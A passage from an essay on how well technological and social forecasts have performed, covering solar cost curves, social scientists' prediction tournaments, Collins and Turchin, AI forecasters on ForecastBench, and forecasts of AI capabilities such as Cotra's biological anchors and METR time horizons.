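The historical reply holds only if rising volume causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues point out that lower prices could instead be leading people to buy more. The Second World War is a useful test because governments ordered weapons to win the war, not in response to falling prices. An Our World in Data article on learning curves describes research showing that prices fell faster as wartime production rose, and more slowly again when demand shrank. This supports Wright's law over Moore's, at least for weapons.

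To see whether knowing about these policies would have improved a forecast, suppose a forecaster in 2010 used Wright's law and assumed that costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative capacity, a common estimate at the time. She would also have needed to guess how much solar capacity the world would install by 2020. The table shows two guesses she might have made from past growth, and what she would have predicted if a historian of energy policy had somehow told her the exact capacity.

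| Assumed growth in capacity, 2010–2020 | Doublings | Predicted 2020 module price, as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every three years | 3.3 | 48 percent |
| Same growth as in 2000–2010 | 4.9 | 34 percent |
| Actual growth | 4.2 | 39 percent |

The actual price in 2020 was about 10 percent of the 2010 price. Perfect knowledge of future volume would have improved the cautious guess only slightly and made the bolder one worse. The policies of the 2000s had already affected that decade's growth figures, so anyone who extrapolated from those figures included the policies' effects without having to understand the policies.

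Most of the error came from how fast prices fell for a given volume. Meng and colleagues thought that widespread policies and social and market forces had probably made all methods underestimate progress. A specialist in Chinese industry might have predicted in 2010 that firms would build too many factories, but would also have had to estimate the effect on prices. The experts in the surveys could consider policy and still did worse than the simple models. Gambhir et al. (2021) show how forecasters could combine cost projections with research on the institutions and firms behind an innovation. To find out whether that helps, someone would have to score such forecasts the way Nagy and colleagues scored theirs.

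Policy knowledge is more clearly useful over short periods. China was due to cancel a 9 percent tax rebate on module exports in April 2026, and an executive quoted by Strategic Energy expected this to add 0.05 to 0.06 yuan per watt, or about 0.8 US cents, to the price. That is almost as much as the price of a nine-cent module would fall in a year under the long-run trend. Someone forecasting the price for late 2026 would have needed to know about the cancellation, but over ten years its effect would be small compared with the trend.

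Politics also affects cost forecasts because it influences how much solar power is deployed. Way and colleagues forecast costs for a given level of deployment and do not try to forecast deployment itself. Their fastest scenario, in which the world largely replaces fossil fuels by around 2050, has about an 80 percent chance of being cheaper than keeping the present energy system. This is a conditional forecast, like McNamara's estimates with and without a test ban. It does not estimate how likely governments are to choose that path, which Way and colleagues expect would take strong policies.

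### Technologies without a long record

The back-tests may also make forecasting look easier than it is, because technologies that fail early leave no long series to test. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten years of cost and production data without a gap. Suppose inventors launch 100 technologies, 20 last long enough to enter such a database, and 15 of those get steadily cheaper. A researcher using the database would find that 75 percent of technologies get steadily cheaper, but the rate among all 100 could be as low as 15 percent.

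Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, including years that a forecaster partway through it could not have seen. Their hindcasts therefore leave out some cases in which a promising early trend did not last. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation.

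This matters less for a forecast of solar prices made in 2010, when the record already covered more than thirty years, than for one made in 1960. The first commercial nuclear plant had opened in 1956, and solar cells had found their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. With such short cost records, nobody could have learned from a curve that nuclear power would become more expensive while solar modules became more than a thousand times cheaper. Experts were little help, since American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

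Identifying successful technologies early is still difficult. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* scored the magazine *MIT Technology Review*'s predictions of breakthrough technologies and found them poor. When records are short, forecasts also depend too much on the forecaster's choice of model. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, found that equally defensible versions of the learning curve gave very different forecasts, even with the same fall in cost per doubling.

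One promising approach is to ask experts about a technology's design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, another 2026 paper, describes a method in which engineers rate how complex each component is and how much it needs adapting to each site. Researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. The method's developers checked it against actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The predicted ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of the observed costs. However, the check covered only technologies that had survived long enough to have useful cost records.

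## Whether social scientists and historians can predict social change

Critics of technological forecasting often advise forecasters to consult sociologists, historians and psychologists. Most of the experts who did worse than simple models at forecasting energy costs were energy specialists, so their results are a poor test of that advice. Other researchers have collected and scored dated forecasts by people who study society for a living.

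### Tetlock's political experts

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and began asking such people for predictions he could check. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Many questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying the same, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The experts did barely better than that. Specialists in a region had no clear advantage over well-read outsiders, and no group of experts reliably beat crude extrapolation.

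The experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy more than their knowledge did. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many small ones. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialities. Adding a historian with a single grand theory to a forecasting team could therefore make its forecasts worse.

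From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran a large team of volunteers in a forecasting contest sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The superforecasters, roughly the best 2 percent, tended to score well on reasoning tests, know a lot about politics, look for evidence against their own views, and revise their forecasts often and by small amounts. About an hour's training, partly in how to use reference classes, raised volunteers' accuracy by around 10 percent. The psychologists improved political forecasts without having a better theory of politics. In a later contest on existential risk, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so knowing the subject was no decisive advantage there either.

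### The Forecasting Collaborative

Most of these questions were about single events. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, a project that the psychologist Igor Grossmann led, tested whether social scientists could predict gradual changes in the things they study. Its twelve questions concerned monthly measures of American society:

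- life satisfaction, and positive and negative emotion, all estimated from posts on Twitter
- support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and political polarisation
- bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans, and the association of careers with men rather than women, with two measures of each

The explicit measure came from people's answers to a questionnaire, and the implicit measure came from how quickly they sorted words and pictures in a test.

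Every team received the same data for January 2017 to March 2020 and forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Halfway through, the teams could revise their forecasts using six more months of data, and new teams could join. The organisers also asked 802 members of the American public to make forecasts from the original data.

To compare measures with different scales, the organisers divided the size of a team's errors by how much the measure normally moved:

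score = average error of the forecast ÷ average change from one month to the next in the past data

If support for a party had typically moved by half a percentage point a month, a team whose forecasts missed by 1.5 points on average would score 3. Lower scores are better. In the first tournament, the teams' average score ranged from 1.04 for explicit bias about careers to more than 5 for support for Republicans.

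The organisers then compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple statistical methods. The first used the average of past values. The second, a random walk, started from the latest value and added random steps like those in the past. The third extended a straight line through past data.

| | First tournament (12 months) | Second tournament (6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
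| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Measures on which scientists clearly beat all three simple methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Measures on which they beat the average of the three | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Measures on which at least one simple method did about as well or better | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Beating all three methods is a harsh standard, because nobody could have known in advance which would do best on a given measure. The average of the three is a fairer comparison, and the scientists beat it modestly in the second tournament. Still, when the organisers looked only at the five best forecasts for each measure, a straight line produced smaller errors about half the time.

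The scientists were clearly more accurate than the public on four measures: life satisfaction, polarisation and the two about careers. They were no better on the other eight.

The first forecasts covered an unusual period, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when George Floyd's murder in May 2020 also set off nationwide protests about racism. The organisers had deliberately chosen subjects on which social scientists had theories about the effects of disease or isolation, so this was a reasonable test of those theories, though a less fair test of how social scientists would do in ordinary years. The organisers recruited mainly among social psychologists, data scientists and researchers who study judgement, so the results provide little evidence about historians or anthropologists.

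### Which teams did better

About half the forecasts used only theory or intuition, with no statistical model, and these were no more accurate than the public's. Teams that used past data did better than both. Simple models beat complicated ones, and adding the expected course of the pandemic to a model did not significantly improve its accuracy.

Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the subject or if the team had taken part in earlier forecasting contests. Multidisciplinary teams also did better. This gives the critics some support, but the effects were small. Team characteristics and methods together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. The measure being predicted explained far more. Teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

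Several of the organisers' explanations for the poor results concern how social scientists work. Many study individuals or small groups under controlled conditions, and an effect found there may be much weaker in a whole country. Their training also emphasises explaining past data over predicting new data. A researcher may correctly find that isolation makes people unhappy and still not know whether average life satisfaction will fall, because government payments in the same month may offset the effect.

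Many teams started their forecasts close to the last few values they had received, and those forecasts were wrong when the pandemic sharply changed several measures. The teams' average error score fell from 3.16 in the first six months to 2.59 in the last six, although forecasts usually get worse with time. By then, some measures had begun returning to their earlier levels.

In October 2026 the political scientist Yascha Mounk similarly complained that social scientists wrongly infer the effects of AI from recent data. The tournament supports part of this complaint. Recent data are a poor guide when a new cause has just appeared or is about to become much stronger. If a program does a tenth of an accountant's work this year and will do most of it in three years, unchanged employment among accountants this year is weak evidence about employment then. But the teams that relied on theory instead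 of data did worse than those that used data, even in a year with a very large new cause. Anyone who sets recent data aside therefore needs another input with its own track record, such as a forecast of how fast the program will improve.

*Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, an assessment from Stanford University in summer 2026, describes political and technological change as almost too fast for academics to analyse. The political scientist Henry Farrell has argued that the social sciences are not ready for AI.

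### Predicting individual lives

Statistical methods also did poorly in a contest about people. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth around the year 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables collected between birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15:

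- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- whether the family was short of money for basic needs
- whether the family had been evicted
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken job training

The teams built their models using the outcomes for half the families. The organisers kept back other families' outcomes to score the predictions.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes how some teams started from theory and earlier research while others let a computer search through many variables. It also points out that the outcomes are hard to compare because some are much rarer than others. Only 6 percent of the families whose outcomes the teams could see had been evicted, so a model that predicts no evictions is right about the other 94 percent.

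Salganik and his colleagues used a measure that takes account of this:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and money troubles, and around 0.05 for the other outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is 89 percent (√0.8) of the error from guessing the average. Elaborate machine-learning models did only slightly better than the organisers' benchmark, which used just four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and one related measurement from age nine.

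The result limits how well statistics can predict what happens to individuals, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts of whole societies. A demographer can often predict next year's deaths in a country to within a few percent without knowing who will die, because many individual surprises cancel out. Solar prices are also averages over thousands of factories and buyers.

To find out why so much remained unpredictable, the team used a method closer to anthropology. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) conducted in-depth interviews with 40 carefully selected families from the same study. Interviews can reveal a helpful relative that no questionnaire asked about, and researchers could add a question about relatives to the next survey. Interviews can also reveal an accident at age twelve, which a survey at age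 nine could not have recorded.

### Collins and the end of the Soviet Union

Sociologists have made at least one famous forecast of an event that most political analysts failed to predict. In 1980 Randall Collins gave lectures arguing that the Soviet Union would decline and break up, and he published the argument in 1986 in *Weberian Sociological Theory*. He based his theory, which had five main principles, on the history of empires.

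1. States with more people and wealth than their rivals tend to win wars and expand.
2. States with enemies on few sides have an advantage over states in the middle of a region.
3. States in the middle tend to break up over the long run.
4. Expansion eventually leaves a few large powers facing each other.
5. A state that holds territory far from its heartland strains its resources and may disintegrate quickly.

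By 1980 the Soviet Union faced hostile powers in Europe, in East Asia and across the oceans, and together they were much richer than it was. It had troops in Eastern Europe and had just sent more to Afghanistan. Collins also noticed that the Soviet constitution divided the country into fifteen republics, each with its own government. These governments had little real power, but he thought the republics could become separate states if the centre weakened.

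The Soviet Union split into those fifteen republics in December 1991. Collins had been right about the direction and much of the form, but he gave no year and expected the process to take decades. His theory also did not include Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms explain much of the timing and why there was so little fighting.

In 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published Collins's own assessment alongside a reply from the economist Timur Kuran. Kuran argued that people under a dictatorship hide what they think, so nobody can see a revolution coming. Suppose a town has ten citizens, each of whom will join a protest once enough others have. The first will protest alone, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten will end up protesting. In a second town, the only difference is that the second citizen is slightly more timid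 and needs two others, so the first will protest alone. The two towns look the same the day before, and even a survey of grievances that everyone answered honestly would barely distinguish them.

Kuran's argument is strong against predicting the date but weaker against what Collins predicted. A geologist may know that a slope is becoming less stable without knowing which rainstorm will bring it down. Daniel Bell made much the same distinction between forecasting slow changes in a society's framework and predicting events.

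A more serious problem is that Collins was one of many people writing about the Soviet future, some of whom would have been right by luck. Hundreds of scholars expected the Soviet Union to last. Emmanuel Todd, a French demographer and anthropologist, also predicted the Soviet system's collapse, in 1976. His best evidence was official figures showing that infant mortality was rising, which he could interpret because he knew that infant deaths seldom rise in an industrial country unless something is badly wrong. To judge Collins's theory properly, someone would have to apply its five principles to every large state at a fixed date and count the correct and incorrect predictions.

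### Turchin and unrest around 2020

Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, made a more exact forecast. In a February 2010 letter to *Nature*, he predicted growing political instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade, with a peak around 2020. He pointed to stagnating wages, widening inequality, rising public debt and a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees.

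The theory behind it comes from the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who used it to explain revolutions in early modern Europe and Asia. Turchin turned it into a number, the political stress index, which he published with its equations in 2013:

stress = potential for mass unrest × competition within the elite × weakness of the state

Ordinary people become easier to mobilise when wages fall behind the economy and many of them are young and live in cities. Competition within the elite grows when there are more ambitious people than positions for them, and some of the losers may turn against the system. The state weakens as its debts rise and trust in it falls. Turchin multiplies these three factors, so a 50 percent rise in each more than triples their product (1.5³ ≈ 3.4).

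His second reason for the date was a pattern in a database of about 1,600 violent political events in the United States since 1780. Unrest peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so continuing the pattern gives 2020. This is trend extrapolation from three peaks, and there was no peak around 1820, when the pattern would also predict one.

In 2020 millions of Americans protested after George Floyd's murder, and some of the protests turned into riots. The following January a crowd stormed the Capitol. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev had already assessed the forecast in *PLOS ONE* in the summer of 2020 and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen dramatically in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries during the decade.

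They were judging Turchin's own forecast, however, and he had not said in 2010 how much unrest would confirm it or how likely that unrest was. Their counts come largely from newspaper reports and so may partly reflect what editors chose to cover. The peak was mild by other measures, since fewer people died in the riots of 2020 than in those of 1967. Many historians also reject the whole approach. A 2012 *Nature* article about Turchin's work quoted a 1999 column in which the historian Robert Darnton wrote that most of his profession had given up believing in general laws of history.

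The vaguer Turchin's prediction of "growing instability" is, the less its success supports his theory. Suppose the theory implies an 80 percent chance of a surge in unrest around 2020, and that one decade in five would have such a surge if the theory were false. Someone who initially gave the theory a 50 percent chance of being true should raise that to 80 percent after the surge (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2)). But if "growing instability" could describe half of all decades, the figure should rise to only 62 percent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5)).

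Even so, the 2010 letter was public, gave a date, and contradicted the common view that rich democracies were stable, which makes it better evidence for using history in forecasts than most accounts given after the event. It also does not belong clearly to either side of the dispute, because Turchin took his variables from a sociologist and historians' data, then worked as statistical forecasters do.

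### AI systems as forecasters

By 2024 AI forecasters had joined these contests. Most consist of a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a program that leads it through research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It searched 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and gave an estimate of 7 percent. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. These similar estimates may all be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040. One reason in the FutureSearch system's answer was that few people would keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness, which is the sort of social consideration that critics say forecasters leave out.

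In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the models. By July 2026 they had lost most or all of that lead on ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs the test and published that report. In autumn 2026 Harford gave the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.9 percent to everything that happened and 31.1 percent to everything that did not would match the superforecasters, with a Brier score of about 0.097 (0.311²).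 Always answering 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The Institute corrects statistically for differences between the questions, but admits that the correction grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. But Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, tested the results of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the market price.

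Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids comparing machines with old human scores by giving people and machines the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. These results put the best AI systems and the best people about level on short-range questions.

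This matters for the dispute because these systems had no special training in sociology or history. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he used to think tacit knowledge of how things tend to go would keep people ahead. He now thinks human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the Ethiopian election board's website. A forecaster who can look up nearly every relevant fact may have less need of a theory, at least for events a few months away, but many of those facts are available only because a survey researcher or historian collected them.

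### Questions about causes

A probability alone is often of little use to decision makers. De Neufville argues that they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. Social scientists spend most of their time on such questions, but the contests described so far hardly test how well they answer them.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists types of questions where nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters match top humans. One type is the conditional forecast, such as the probability of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters.

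Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad at the time of an election, and the result does not affect the economy.

| Economy at the election | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy a year later, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 percent | 60 percent |
| Good | 40 percent | 20 percent |

In this example, the chance of a bad economy a year later is about 47 percent if the Democrats win and 30 percent if the Republicans win. Both figures are correct, but they don't show that Democrats harm the economy, because bad times make a Democratic victory more likely and tend to last. Comparing the two parties within each row avoids this error.

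An AI system could make such comparisons for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, far too many for a team of people. Someone still has to know which variables belong in the table. Leaving out the state of the economy gives the wrong answer here, and holding constant something the election itself changed, such as a new tax, could hide a real effect. Economists, sociologists and historians can contribute that knowledge even if they cannot predict who will win.

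Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is therefore experimenting with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect. Skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to real societies, which don't follow programmed rules.

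AI progress is also on Alexander's list, though people and machines have already made many forecasts of it. Both have repeatedly underestimated it. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September. This case alone proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, but most of the errors have been underestimates.

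## Forecasts of what AI systems can do

The best-documented of these underestimates dates from 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would build transformative AI. She meant AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably have to be about as capable as a person. Solar forecasters had decades of prices to work from, but transformative AI did not yet exist, so Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation it would need.

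### Biological anchors

Alexander describes her method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In outline, it has five steps.

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with today's methods, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Lower that figure over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train.
4. Project how fast computation will get cheaper and how much developers will spend on it.
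5. Find the year in which they can afford what they need.

Cotra took a weighted average of several comparisons with biology because nobody knew which one was right. Some started from the human brain and differed in how far ahead the system would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution, almost all of it in nematode worms. Her median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

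*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, checks the inputs to Cotra's model using a report card by John Crox. Crox compared her assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, with data from the research group Epoch AI. The key quantity is effective computation, which is the amount of computation a developer can afford multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but between 2020 and 2025 it grew 10.7-fold a year. They were close on spending and on the price of chips, so they largely foresaw the boom in data centres. But they assumed that training methods would become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200 percent.

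Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and the target at about twelve powers of ten, so in a simplified calculation the wait in years is 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth).

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Correcting only the amount of computation | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Correcting only the efficiency of methods | 8.3-fold | 13 |
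| Correcting both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

(Cotra's own dates were later than the first row implies, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after a few years.) The strange comparisons with worms and brains mattered much less, because at the forecast rate, overestimating the requirement tenfold delays the predicted date by less than two years.

Cotra took her efficiency figure mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress than that, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things, and in 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, guessed that efficiency would improve faster than she assumed. So people could see the weak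 point beforehand, although Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra.

One of the inputs to her forecast was badly wrong, and with Epoch's figures Davidson's version of the model gives 2030. Alexander calls her headline date twenty years too late, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because he is comparing it with newer forecasts and nobody has yet built the system in question.

### Task length in human time

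Cotra projected what developers would put into AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests such systems, measures what they can do with software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers to do a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

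chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50 percent when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon. METR also publishes a stricter 80 percent horizon, which is a quarter of *h* if *b* is 1. Both horizons measure the time a person needs, and the model usually spends much less time working.

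*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of METR's original March 2025 paper, gives the horizon as two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). The horizon had doubled about every seven months. Extending this trend requires assuming a doubling time, and small differences in that assumption soon lead to large differences in the projected horizon. The table starts from a horizon of one hour.

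| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 28 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 128 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 hours | 219 hours |

METR noted in its first report that progress might have sped up recently. Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated tenfold growth a year and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

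The slowdown had not happened by 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months and says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling the 50 minutes of February 2025 every seven months gives less than 7 hours by that date, while doubling it every four months gives about 32 hours, which is close to a working week.

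METR's time horizons are uncertain, partly because many of the human task times are estimates. In January, the suite used in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are still estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Forecasters can tolerate an error of that size because, with a four-month doubling time, it moves a predicted date by about five months.

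Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that also affects estimates of how fast time horizons grow. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons passed through this range mostly in 2023 and 2024, which may account for some of the acceleration people saw then. It cannot explain the growth since, because by 2025 the horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

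Cotra, who now works at METR, has used its measure for her own forecasts. In January 2026, when the best model was at about five hours, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and an 80 percent chance that the figure would be under 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The working week that Faisal reports lies between her two forecasts. She also doubts that the measure makes sense for much longer tasks. Ten people can't split the debugging of one error, but a month's programming usually divides into parts, so a model that can do 80-hour tasks might be able to do projects of almost any length.

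### Predictions for 2025, test by test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for AI systems. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on how high the best benchmark scores would be by the end of the year. Some of the starting scores changed while the survey was open because OpenAI announced a strong new model, o3. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

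| Benchmark | Subject | Score at the start (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

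This is a good record for forecasts a year ahead, especially since several scores more than doubled. But the respondents were not typical. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly. Those who expected that level of AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, which suggests that the good record did not come simply from guessing high.

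The forecasters did worse on the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. They gave a 60 percent chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65 percent for the ability to act independently, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three levels rose. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, though three questions is a very small sample.

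Most individual forecasters are also far too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 and told them to give ranges with a 90 percent chance of containing the answer. When they forecast how well AI would do in a programming contest, so many of their ranges were narrow and far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them.

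### The expert panel and Todd's scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best 80 percent time horizon was then 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

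Starting from 1.5 hours and doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The experts' median therefore matches METR's long-run trend rather than the faster one that several people had measured by then, which gives 6.4 hours. For later dates, the experts were more cautious than both trends. An 80 percent horizon of eight hours would arrive in September 2027 on the slow trend and in February 2027 on the fast one, but the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

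The same experts gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means roughly AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work at an affordable cost. Assuming the panel does come to agree, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, close to Cotra's original date. This is only a weak reason not to dismiss the 2050s. The experts underestimated progress over the next eight months, so there is little reason to expect their forecast over 24 years to be precise.

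Such surveys need careful reading. LEAP's first report said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had been asked to predict what share of panellists would choose that scenario as the best description of events. If everyone is certain that 23 panellists in 100 will choose it and the rest will choose something slower, the answer is 23 percent even though nobody expects it to be the most popular choice. After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

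One of LEAP's panellists has scored himself in public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts by himself and others. These are some of his own:

| Subject | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
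| 80 percent time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | About $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, except on revenue, where his forecast may have been too high. Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium problem. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted fast progress in mathematics, and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

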